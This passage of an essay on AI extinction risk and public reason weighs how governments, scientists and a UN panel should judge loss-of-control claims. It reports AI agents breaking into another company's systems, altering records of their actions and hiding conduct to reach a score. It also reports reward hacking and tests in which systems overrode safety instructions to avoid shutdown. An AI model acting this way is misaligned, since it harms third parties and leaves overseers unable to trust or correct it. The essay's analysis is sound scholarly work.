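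The UN panel published its brief in September. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio, the panel's co-chair, lists three conditions that researchers had long expected to lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. He says all three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel does not predict severe loss of control or give a probability or date for it, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will remain controllable.

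The panel offers two compatible explanations: OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, and current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and knowingly break safety instructions. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accept only the first. In their view the system worked as built, because harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few rules. They think the company's legal liability already justifies action, without appeal to catastrophe. They also warn against treating the agents' written reasoning as a record of intentions, since it is only text that plausibly follows from the training data and the context.

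This warning weakens some of the evidence, because METR relied on the agents' written reasoning to infer why they joined the attack. It doesn't weaken the evidence of what the agents did, such as altering records of their own actions. Tucker and colleagues also concede more to the theoretical argument than they may intend. If a fixed goal and a lack of legitimate options are enough to make agents break into another company, a developer can cause serious harm just by specifying a goal badly, which is close to the second premise.

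The disagreement matters most for predicting how similar agents will behave. If OpenAI's setup was at fault, they should behave well in a secure test with clear rules, but if their training was at fault, some should still cheat and hide it. Developers and outside testers can check this, so shared standards could settle the dispute over the cause.

The step from this breach to a catastrophe can't yet be settled. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for some time, but people eventually stopped them, and the known damage was limited. The argument depends on there being later agents that nobody can stop. No contained incident can show directly that such agents will exist, because in each one people regained control. A series of incidents in which agents became steadily harder to detect and stop would make the step more plausible, but it would still be an extrapolation, as the panel recognises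 in leaving it open.

### The premises one by one

The table sets out a shared standard for each premise and the kind of support it has so far.

| Premise | Shared standard | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems will pursue goals autonomously | Whether a system finds new means to the same end without instructions | Mostly observation |
| Developers will not reliably give them the right goals | How often systems fail in tests and in use | Observation of current systems, extrapolation to later ones |
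| They will be capable enough to gain power over people | Tests of ability, and how closely any analogy fits | Some observation, with theory, analogy and extrapolation |
| The result will be disastrous and permanent | Shared values for the harm, but nothing yet for its permanence | Theory and analogy |

The premise about autonomous goals is accessible, at least in a modest form. The panel says in its brief that it uses words such as "goal" and "seek" as shorthand for observable behaviour, without implying a humanlike mind (quoted in Tucker et al.). In this sense the OpenAI agents had a goal, a passing score, and kept finding new ways to reach it. A minister who denied this would be ignoring public evidence. But the minister could reasonably doubt that future systems will have lasting goals of their own that carry over from one task to the next, since these agents were pursuing a score that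 OpenAI had set.

The premise about giving AI the right goals is accessible if the coalition limits it to current methods. Engineers judge any product by how often it fails, and the failures of current methods are well documented. One kind is reward hacking, in which a system trained by trial and error earns its reward in a way its developers never intended. According to Forlini, OpenAI says that it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, but that some still slip through as its models and training tasks become more complex. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026), as quoted by the news outlet Rudaw, similarly concludes that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions." The report also describes laboratory tests in which systems overrode their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

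The claim that developers will still be unable to give a superintelligence the right goals when it arrives is a forecast about research. The coalition can predict this from the failures so far, while the minister can predict success from the problems already fixed. Neither makes a gross error, so both may use their forecasts in public on Badano and Bonotti's account. On Ward and Creel's stricter account, the coalition should instead say that nobody has yet shown how to give such a system the right goals, because the minister can check that claim.

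The premise about power combines a claim about what AI will be able to do with one about what it will tend to do. Tests can measure abilities, and the agents showed that they could break into a company's systems. But to take control from humanity, an AI would need to do much more, including succeed over a long period against people trying to stop it. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, thinks takeover is unlikely for now because AI agents are far less reliable than they are capable, though he expects this gap to close eventually. Since researchers can measure reliability as well as ability, both sides can track this part of the dispute.

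There is less evidence about what AI will tend to do. Hundreds of agents sought access they did not have and hid what they were doing because it helped them towards a score. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of behaviour, but the case is narrow. The agents sought information about a scorer, and nothing in METR and Redwood's findings suggests that they sought power over people. The comparison with species that humans drove to extinction does not settle the question either. People can agree that an analogy is only as good as the similarities behind it and still disagree about whether AI resembles a species in the ways that matter.

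The coalition would do better here with a conditional claim, like the one about rats and people. If AI systems come to outperform people at hacking, planning and persuasion, and if they still break rules to reach their goals, people may be unable to stop them. This claim is accessible because the minister can assess it by the standards people apply to any contest between unequal opponents, and it is quite hard to reject. The claim that both conditions will be met is still a forecast.

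The claim that the result will be disastrous and permanent is the least accessible of the four. Nobody disputes its moral part. The usual argument for permanence is that a system able to take control could also keep it by preventing people from switching it off. That follows if the system is strong enough, but nobody can observe how strong it would have to be, or whether people would find some way to recover. No amount of study would give the minister this information today, so the premise fails Ward and Creel's test as a flat prediction. The hedged claim that humanity might not recover from such a loss of control passes, but it supports only the conclusion that a permanent disaster is possible.

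The minister's usual replies are no more accessible. The claim that people could always switch such a system off, or would recover if they couldn't, is also an unhedged prediction about machines that nobody has built, and the minister would have to qualify it in the same way.

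## Who is entitled to judge the risk

Suppose the coalition and the minister both hedge their claims as carefully as Ward and Creel recommend. They might then agree that AI systems could escape control and that nobody knows how likely this is. Somebody still has to decide whether that is enough to justify the cap, and the decision combines three judgements:

- how likely the harm is
- how much evidence is enough to act on
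- what level of risk is acceptable

Statisticians know quite precisely how often motorcyclists die, but a government can't decide from those figures alone whether to allow motorcycles. It also has to judge whether the risk is acceptable, which depends on what riders get in return, whether they chose the danger and whom else it threatens. Regulators also have to judge how much evidence is enough. If some patients who take a new drug develop liver disease, the regulator has to decide how many cases justify withdrawing the drug before anyone knows that it is the cause.

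Scientists are the obvious people to estimate how likely a harm is, but they have no special claim to decide which risks other people should bear. How much evidence is enough also depends partly on values, even though it looks like a scientific question.

### Inductive risk

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists must make a value judgement to accept or reject a hypothesis. Evidence never fully proves a general conclusion, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough, and that decision should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. Philosophers call the chance of such an error inductive risk.

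Suppose two panels of scientists advise the coalition on whether training runs above the cap would lead to human extinction. They read the same evidence and both estimate the probability at 0.1%. They also agree that a false alarm would mean a needless ban that slows medicine and economic growth, and that a missed disaster would kill everyone. Let *p* be the probability of disaster, *F* the badness of a false alarm and *M* the badness of a missed disaster. If the panels compare only these two mistakes, a ban is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

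Panel A considers a missed disaster 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, so its threshold is about 0.01%, and it reports that the runs are too dangerous to allow. Panel B gives more weight to the people whom a needless ban would leave poor or ill. It considers the disaster only 100 times as bad, so its threshold is about 1%, and it reports that the evidence is insufficient. A minister who saw only the two conclusions would think the panels disagreed about AI, when they reached different conclusions because they weighed the two errors differently.

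The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, since they can report a probability and let others choose the threshold. This would help here, because the minister would see that both panels estimate 0.1%. But scientists also make value judgements when they estimate a probability. The philosopher Heather Douglas describes toxicologists who studied whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Many liver slides showed only borderline signs of cancer, and the toxicologists had to decide how to count them.

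People who test AI systems face the same kind of choice. If they read 1,000 records of an AI agent's work and find 20 clear deceptions and 60 doubtful ones, they could report a deception rate of 2%, or 8% if they count the doubtful cases. They have more reason to count them if they fear missing a dangerous system more than raising a false alarm.

### Why advisers must follow public reason

Rawls asked judges, officials, candidates and voters, but not scientists, to follow public reason. He placed universities and scientific societies in the "background culture", where people may argue from any outlook. That division makes sense if scientists supply only facts and officials add the values. Badano argues in *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries* that inductive risk undermines this division, at least for scientists who advise governments.

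One of Badano's examples is SAGE, the scientific group that advised the British government during the COVID-19 pandemic. Suppose the government wants each infected person to infect fewer than one other on average, and asks whether this still requires a lockdown. Advisers who put the interests of industry first will demand very strong evidence before they call the lockdown necessary. The government may then lift it without realising that the advice depended on their concern for industry. Officials who follow public reason achieve little if somebody's private values have already shaped the facts they rely on, so Badano concludes that advisers must follow it too. Researchers may choose their own values but should disclose them, so that advisers can work out how a study's conclusions would change with different ones.

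An adviser must not rely on values that depend on a religion or any other complete view of life. The adviser must also treat people as free and equal, and put basic rights and opportunities ahead of the general good. Badano shows how these requirements could settle a statistical question. A study of science departments found that they had kept 41% of their women and 47.2% of their men. One accepted test gives a p-value of exactly 0.05, the usual cut-off for statistical significance, and another gives 0.047, so scientists can defend calling the gap significant or not significant. He thinks an adviser should call it significant, because overlooking discrimination would damage equal opportunity, whereas a false alarm would mainly waste public money.

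Applied to AI, these requirements exclude some values on both sides. An adviser can't lower the threshold on the grounds that extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, because that relies on a disputed view about people who may never exist. Raising it on the grounds that humanity ought to make way for superior machines is also excluded, since that view is even more disputed. Almost everyone can accept concern for the lives of people now alive, and the priority for basic rights counts against trading those lives for company profits. But these values don't settle whether Panel A or Panel B is right, since a needless ban could also cause deaths by delaying medicines. Badano expects reasonable advisers to disagree and thinks they may sometimes have to vote.

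He also thinks that scientists who advise a single elected government should use that government's values, if these are reasonable, while committees that write reports for many governments may use their own. The coalition's technical body resembles such a committee. It would set the third country's threshold using values that nobody there had any say in. Disclosure would help somewhat, because the country could then work out what the same evidence implies at its own threshold.

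### Who might judge

Researchers at AI companies have seen evidence that nobody else has. But many of them own shares in the company, and their analysis is not always good. In February 2026 Anthropic reported on the risks of automating AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how staff used the models, which had a small sample and questions that were too coarse. The report also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that METR describes as non-public.

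Outside scientists have less at stake, though they depend on the companies for access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for the evaluators the company works with, including that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and promises METR access similar to an employee's. Earlier arrangements gave evaluators less access. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It redacted nothing, but readers had to take the reviewers' word that its right to do so had not affected their conclusions.

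Even with better access, an outside scientist could check a company's calculations and still be unable to check its claim that a model is safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

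Trained forecasters could in principle estimate likelihood better than either group, although the objections to their record on extinction apply here. But even a perfect forecaster would supply only *p*. Being good at predicting elections doesn't make anyone better at judging how bad a needless ban would be compared with a missed disaster.

Governments have a better claim to judge how much risk is acceptable. They routinely decide how much danger to allow on roads and near chemical plants, and voters can remove them if they decide badly. They can also force companies to hand over evidence. But they depend on advisers to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and a government that ignores its advisers may be no better informed than its voters.

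Citizens' assemblies offer another way to judge acceptable risk. The organisers choose residents by lot, have them question experts who disagree, and then ask for recommendations. Some philosophers of science, including Douglas, favour similar deliberative exercises for finding the values scientists should use. Badano objects that agreement among some citizens does not make values legitimate, since the citizens may be biased or mistaken. He adds that if organisers exclude citizens with unacceptable values, the legitimacy of the result depends mostly on the criteria for excluding them. This is a good objection to treating an assembly's verdict as final, but not to asking for its advice.

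An assembly probably couldn't settle how likely extinction is, because the participants in the 2023 collaboration failed to do so in eight weeks. The organisers could instead ask members whether they would accept the benefits of larger models if the risk of extinction were 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Their answers would give the third country its own threshold, which it could apply to whatever estimate its scientists later found credible.

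It seems best to leave estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe mainly to scientists and forecasters, and to let the people who would bear the risk decide, through their governments and assemblies, how much is acceptable. Both groups need to help decide how much evidence is enough, because scientists know which errors are possible and citizens know how much each error would matter to them.

### Whether knowing more gives a right to rule

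The philosopher David Estlund calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer that the group that best judges a risk should decide what to do about it. His objection grants that experts would produce better results but denies that this alone gives them authority (Rost 2026, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*). The political scientist Robert Dahl had a more practical doubt. He thought that rule by experts would demand more knowledge and virtue than any identifiable group has ever shown.

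Raz's account of authority offers the coalition some support, since people may have reason to obey whoever helps them act on their own reasons. But Rost points out that the account applies only where subjects can evaluate the authority's performance. Patients can see whether a doctor's treatments tend to work, but the third country has no comparable record of the coalition preventing extinctions, and even a successful ban would not create one.

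Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, start from humanity's survival and reach a conclusion that is less favourable to democracy. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing, among other things, which generation they belong to. Such people would want earlier generations to have followed principles that kept humanity alive. They would also know some general facts about democracies. Voters gain little by informing themselves, because one vote rarely changes the result, and they suffer almost nothing for holding irrational political beliefs. Politicians win elections with benefits that voters can see soon, and leave the burdens to people who cannot yet vote.

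Porter and Gibbons conclude that the people choosing have a reason to reject democracy as a requirement of justice. They compare democracy to a racehorse with three legs in casts. The other horses might be worse off, but a sensible gambler would hesitate to bet everything on this one. They would therefore allow societies to experiment with other systems, such as giving better-informed citizens more influence or choosing lawmakers by lot, as long as people kept their other basic rights. They don't know which system would best protect humanity, and they accept that other considerations, such as the self-respect that equal citizenship gives people, may outweigh this one.

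This argument is compatible with Estlund's objection because it appeals to everyone's interest in survival, not to the superior rank of those who know more. But it gives the coalition little help. Porter and Gibbons rest their case on risks such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and mention misaligned AI as a risk whose status people dispute. A society that wanted to give more influence to those who understand AI risk would also have to identify them, and the coalition and the third country disagree partly about who they are. An exam in machine learning would not help, since people who could pass it give estimates of the risk from near zero to 70%.

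The experiments would also be hard to evaluate. Porter and Gibbons acknowledge that nobody can wait for a catastrophe to see which system handles it best, so they judge a system by whether it generally makes informed, rational and long-term decisions. By that measure, a society might have good reason to set up a council for long-term risks or an assembly chosen by lot, but it would have no reason to submit to another country's experts.

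### How lay people can decide whom to trust

Most people in the third country will never read a machine learning paper, so they need some way to choose between experts. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks a person with a high school diploma and an internet connection can do this by checking the experts' credentials, their honesty and responsibility, and how far they agree with one another. *Does public justification face an 'expert problem'?* (Reid 2024) examines her proposal in light of COVID-19.

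Reid thinks the criteria suit climate change, on which experts largely agree, but worked much worse in the pandemic. The evidence changed within weeks, and specialists disagreed about which measures were effective. With little consensus, people had to rely more on credentials, and it was unclear who counted as an expert. Political pressure and self-interest could also distort the judgement of both experts and lay people.

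Credentials do little to show which experts to trust on AI catastrophe. There is no degree in preventing human extinction by AI, and experts have no consensus on the size of the risk. Prominent researchers such as Hinton and LeCun disagree about it. A layperson can more easily check an expert's honesty by finding out who employs them, whether they answer objections, and whether they have ever changed their mind when the evidence went against them. These judgments can still be wrong, and prejudice about the kind of person who is speaking can distort them.

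A careful resident who applies Anderson's criteria should therefore put little trust in either side's estimate. The criteria do support narrower claims, such as the claim that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Experts who disagree about extinction generally accept this, and OpenAI has confirmed it, so a minister who denied it would be rejecting a claim that lay people have good reason to believe.

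Reid's wider complaint is that theories of public justification had no good way to handle expertise during the pandemic. The difficulty is again how far to idealise people. If a theory sets a high standard of knowledge and effort, people who don't defer to experts count as unreasonable, even when they reasoned quite well with the time and information they had. If the standard is low, nearly any factual claim is open to reasonable disagreement. Either kind of theory can rule out President Trump's suggestion that sunlight inside the body might treat COVID-19, but neither gives much guidance on harder questions, such as how well a lockdown works. Most people want policy to follow expert advice, but not uncritically, and Reid finds that existing theories don't explain how to do this.

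The AI dispute makes this problem worse in one way. During the pandemic, people could see from new case numbers within weeks that an expert had been wrong, but no such feedback exists for extinction. The problem is also simpler in that nobody can demand simple deference to the experts on AI catastrophe, because they contradict each other. But public justification could then become too permissive, letting each side rely on its own version of the facts. Treating each factual claim separately avoids this for claims such as the breach, but not for the overall probability.

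Reid discusses two proposals for improving lay judgement. People could pay more attention to the gaps in their knowledge and their tendency to be overconfident. They could also question experts directly, as the political theorist Melissa Lane suggests, which is a further argument for assemblies. Both take time, and Reid warns that some people would have to give up far more than others. Someone whose friends and community all distrust the experts stands to lose a lot by changing their mind.

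### Evidence that the public cannot see

These methods assume that at least the experts can discuss the evidence openly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, contains a finding whose evidence experts could not discuss openly. It concerns how much faster Anthropic is developing AI, partly because AI now does some of the research. This matters because the experts surveyed in 2026 gave much higher estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe for a world of rapid progress.

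According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

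Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. METR reported that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

The public therefore has a conclusion and a minority of the best evidence for it, and the published evidence is fairly weak. Bot Mutiny reports that the main published measure, an index of benchmark scores, gives a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gives 1.4. A minister who saw only this evidence could reasonably doubt that progress had doubled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic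 also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, and takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one.

Secrecy had already affected what the public knew. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher than two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. The public statement may not have been false, but it left readers more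 confident than the company was.

Governments have asked others to trust secret evidence before. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. He played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs, but much of the case depended on sources that other governments could not question. His claim about mobile biological weapons laboratories came mainly from an informant codenamed Curveball, whose reliability German intelligence doubted. France, Germany and Russia wanted inspections to continue, but the United States and its allies invaded in March. Their investigators later found no stockpiles of the weapons.

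METR is in a better position than Powell was in some respects. It does not work for the company it assessed, it disclosed that there were redactions, and it stressed its own uncertainty. Anthropic's interests are less clear-cut than those of a government preparing for war. Evidence of rapid acceleration could bring regulation that limits the company, but could also impress investors. The reason Anthropic gave for the redactions is plausible whether or not AI is dangerous, and also suits a company that wants to stay ahead of its competitors.

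In both cases, outsiders could not test the decisive evidence. The states that held out in 2003 were right about the weapons, but their refusal would have been reasonable even if the weapons had existed, because nobody had given them enough evidence to judge. By the same reasoning, the third country may treat METR's conclusion as testimony from a fairly trustworthy source. That is some reason to take rapid progress seriously and a good reason to ask for more evidence. It isn't enough to justify a ban, especially since METR's finding is about the speed of development, not the chance of catastrophe.

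There are ways to reduce the problem without publishing everything. Mowshowitz suggests that the American Congress should see the full report and subpoena the company for what else it knows. Americans' representatives could then judge for them, but residents of the third country would still depend on foreigners. The coalition could let experts the third country trusts read the evidence under a duty of secrecy. An international panel could do the same for many countries, if they had reason to accept how it works. Cotra thinks we cannot develop safety standards at all "if we have to rely on opaque judgment". That is too strong if she means every judgement, because courts and arms inspectors use confidential evidence, but it seems right for a worldwide ban. Supporters of a ban should base their case on evidence they can publish and use secret evidence only to add to it.

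### The estimates of 241 AI models

If human judges have conflicting interests and disagree, AI systems might seem like a good alternative. In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question from the 2023 researcher survey. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The human researchers' answers varied five times as much. Most models named loss of control as the most likely cause.

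Kauk warns that the language models' estimates are probably not 241 independent judgements and may convey a consensus that humans don't have. Agreement is strong evidence only if the judges could have made different mistakes. The models learn from much of the same text, including the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys or experts. Their developers also train them in similar ways to give acceptable answers.

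Suppose each judge's estimate is equally unreliable and the errors of any two judges have a correlation *r*. Averaging *n* of them then reduces error only as much as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. If *r* were 0.5, averaging the 241 models would reduce error about as much as averaging two independent ones. Kauk did not measure this correlation, and it cannot be inferred from the narrow spread of the answers, because models that all made the same error would agree perfectly.

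Some results are harder to explain as repetition of human opinion. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. Better models may assess the danger more accurately, but they may also have memorized the published estimates better or been trained differently by their developers. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates, which would be surprising if the models were deriving them independently. Kauk suggests checking whether the estimates persist when developers leave published figures out of the training data, and whether they correlate with the models' measured abilities.

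Until then, the study is evidence about what AI models tell their users, and the coalition should not count the median of 10% as support for its own estimate. If the median had been 0.1%, the minister could not have used it either.

Even if a later system passed these tests and predicted the effects of AI better than any human, Estlund's objection would still apply to it. Rost argues that its authority would also fail the basic demand of public reason if people could not follow its reasons. The coalition could then offer the third country only the system's conclusions.

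## Justifying the assessment procedure instead of its verdict

The coalition could seek agreement with the third country on who should assess the danger and by what rules, rather than keep trying to convince it of the coalition's own estimate. Both sides would respect the result, whichever way it went. People do something similar when they disagree about a defendant's guilt and leave the question to a jury.

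### Estlund's argument

The best-known account of this idea is Estlund's epistemic proceduralism, set out in *Democratic Authority* (2008). On this view, a decision can bind people who think it wrong because all reasonable people can recognise that the procedure behind it tends to get things right.

He reaches this view by rejecting two simpler ones. The first is that a fair procedure is enough. Tossing a coin over the cap would favour neither the coalition nor the third country, but nobody would want a coin toss to decide whether to risk extinction. People evidently also want a procedure to respond to evidence. The second is that a decision binds people if it is correct. But the minister thinks the cap is a mistake, so anyone who demands compliance because the cap is correct is asking the minister to concede the point in dispute.

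A jury's verdict avoids both problems. Jurors hear both sides and examine evidence, so they convict the guilty more reliably than a coin toss would, and their verdict stands even when it is wrong. A prison officer has to respect the verdict but doesn't have to believe it. An officer who thinks a prisoner is innocent may say so and support an appeal, but may not release the prisoner.

In outline, a procedure can bind dissenters in this way if it meets four conditions:

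1. The question has a right answer that does not depend on the procedure.
2. The procedure finds that answer more often than a random choice would.
3. Every qualified point of view can accept that it does.
4. No other procedure that they could all accept does better.

In Estlund's argument, "qualified" has roughly the role that "reasonable" has in Rawls's. Estlund does not give power to the wise, because qualified people can always dispute who the wise are.

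Whether AI would cause a catastrophe has a right answer. Estlund also thinks that people can judge a procedure partly by how well it avoids disasters everyone recognises, such as famine and genocide, and extinction belongs on that list. But it is hard to show that any procedure predicts extinction better than chance, because forecasters have no track record on it. A good record on nearer-term questions would only partly reassure the minister.

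### Peter's version

In *Democratic Legitimacy* (2009), the philosopher Fabienne Peter defends "pure" epistemic proceduralism, on which a decision's legitimacy depends on how people inquired together, not on whether their procedure tends towards the right answer. People can judge how the inquiry was conducted without an independent standard of correctness. Peter draws on the philosopher of science Helen Longino, who thought a community produces knowledge when it has public places for criticism, changes its views in response, shares standards for evaluating claims, and takes arguments seriously whoever makes them.

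This has a practical advantage in the AI dispute, because the minister could check this year whether all of Longino's conditions are met. But assessors could criticise each other well and still miss a danger that kills everyone. Peter can reply that people can reach the right answer only through inquiry, so an independent standard would not help them choose. That is true, but people would still abandon a procedure if they learned that open criticism made its predictions worse. It seems best to treat Longino's conditions as signs that a procedure is reliable, since Estlund's view requires reliability on extinction, which nobody can measure directly.

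### Why many judges can beat one

There is a mathematical reason to expect a group to do better than its members. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published what people now call the jury theorem. Suppose 101 judges vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right 55% of the time, and their errors are independent. A correct majority needs at least 51 correct votes, so its probability is

Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(101 − *k*), for *k* from 51 to 101,

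where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of 101. The sum is about 84%. On average 55 or 56 judges vote correctly, and the number typically varies by about five either way, so it falls to 50 or below only about one time in six. With 1,001 judges, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each judge is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right just 16% of the time, and adding judges makes things worse.

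The result also depends on the judges' errors being independent. Suppose three teachers each trained about a third of the judges, and every judge repeats their teacher's answer. Each judge is still right 55% of the time, but the vote is now effectively among three people, and the majority is right only 57% of the time.

Shared sources limit how accurate a group can be. Suppose all the judges rely on the same research, which is misleading one time in five. Each judge is right 65% of the time when the research is sound and 15% of the time when it is misleading, which again averages 55%. The majority of a large group will almost always be right in the first case and wrong in the second, so it is right about 80% of the time, and adding more judges would not help.

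Selection can do more damage than either. Suppose the organisers pick 15 of the 101 judges because they already hold a certain view, and that view is wrong. The other 86 must then supply all 51 correct votes needed for a majority, which happens only about 24% of the time. This is a worry for AI because people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to make a career of studying it, while people who expect none are more likely to build the systems.

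The theorem helps in deciding what to ask about a scientific panel, although Estlund does not rest his theory on it and no such panel settles the size of a risk by a yes-or-no vote. One can infer little about a panel's reliability from the number of members without knowing where they trained, what they read and who chose them.

### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations has set up a body that could serve as the common assessor, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted without a vote that August, gives the panel 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and write an annual summary report, along with briefs on particular topics such as the one on the Hugging Face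 breach. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they may describe the evidence on loss of control but may not recommend a cap. They also may not cover military AI, which leaves a gap in any overall estimate of the danger.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them for their expertise, their range of disciplines, and the balance of regions and sexes, with no more than two of any nationality or employer. The criteria did not include a candidate's view of catastrophic risk. The 40 members come from 37 countries, but they may still have learned machine learning from the same textbooks and papers.

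The appointments went to a recorded vote in February 2026 because the United States asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against (Paraguay and the United States), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said helped manage a large state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour and urged the members to agree and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

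The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs in March. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, after more than 60 online meetings. In the executive summary, it warns that the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no probability. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

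The panel shows ministers only some of the limits of this consensus. It gives seven examples of areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs and how much AI helps non-state groups make biological weapons. Loss of control is not among the seven. The panel does say that reliable methods of keeping control over highly autonomous systems are lacking, but members could agree on that while holding very different estimates of the risk of extinction. Readers cannot tell whether the members discussed their estimates or how far apart those estimates were.

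The co-chairs went further than the report when they launched it. In a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Ressa says that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" are too high. That is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, not how likely harm is. A minister who hears it from a co-chair could reasonably suspect that the panel had already decided on policy, even though Ressa may be right and members are free to speak for themselves.

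The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a draft resolution on AI governance in November over objections from the United States and the European Union. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 79 votes in favor, 57 against and 47 abstentions. Support was much lower than in February, but the two votes were about different things. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reports that the November draft came from Russia and expressed support for the work of the panel and of the UN's annual AI governance meeting. The EU had welcomed the panel in February, so its objection is only weak evidence that it has lost confidence in the scientists.

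### The dispute over conflicts of interest

Candidates for the panel had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*) pointed out that the panel had not published any individual declarations. It had named its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that they describe as rooted in technology wealth, but had not said how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

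They also question the panel's sources. The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers. If that evidence is misleading, all 40 members could make the same mistake, like the judges who read the same research.

The dispute intensified in September. Four days after the panel published its brief on OpenAI's agents, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

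A tie to a company's backers doesn't show which way a panel is biased. An investor might want the danger played down to avoid regulation, but some early backers of AI companies also fund research into catastrophic risk and may want people to take it seriously. The brief was critical of OpenAI. Readers can accept what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found about the company's cybersecurity without trusting the panel's members, because OpenAI and outside investigators have published evidence about the breach. The conflicts of interest matter more for the panel's claims about future systems, where readers must rely mostly on the members' judgement.

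In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Excluding all such people would deprive the panel of much of its knowledge of the most advanced systems. Requiring them to declare their interests and withdraw from drafting text about their own employers would preserve more of that knowledge. Tucker and colleagues want a standing committee to enforce such rules, and note that the European Medicines Agency already publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database.

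### Two other ways to organise an assessment

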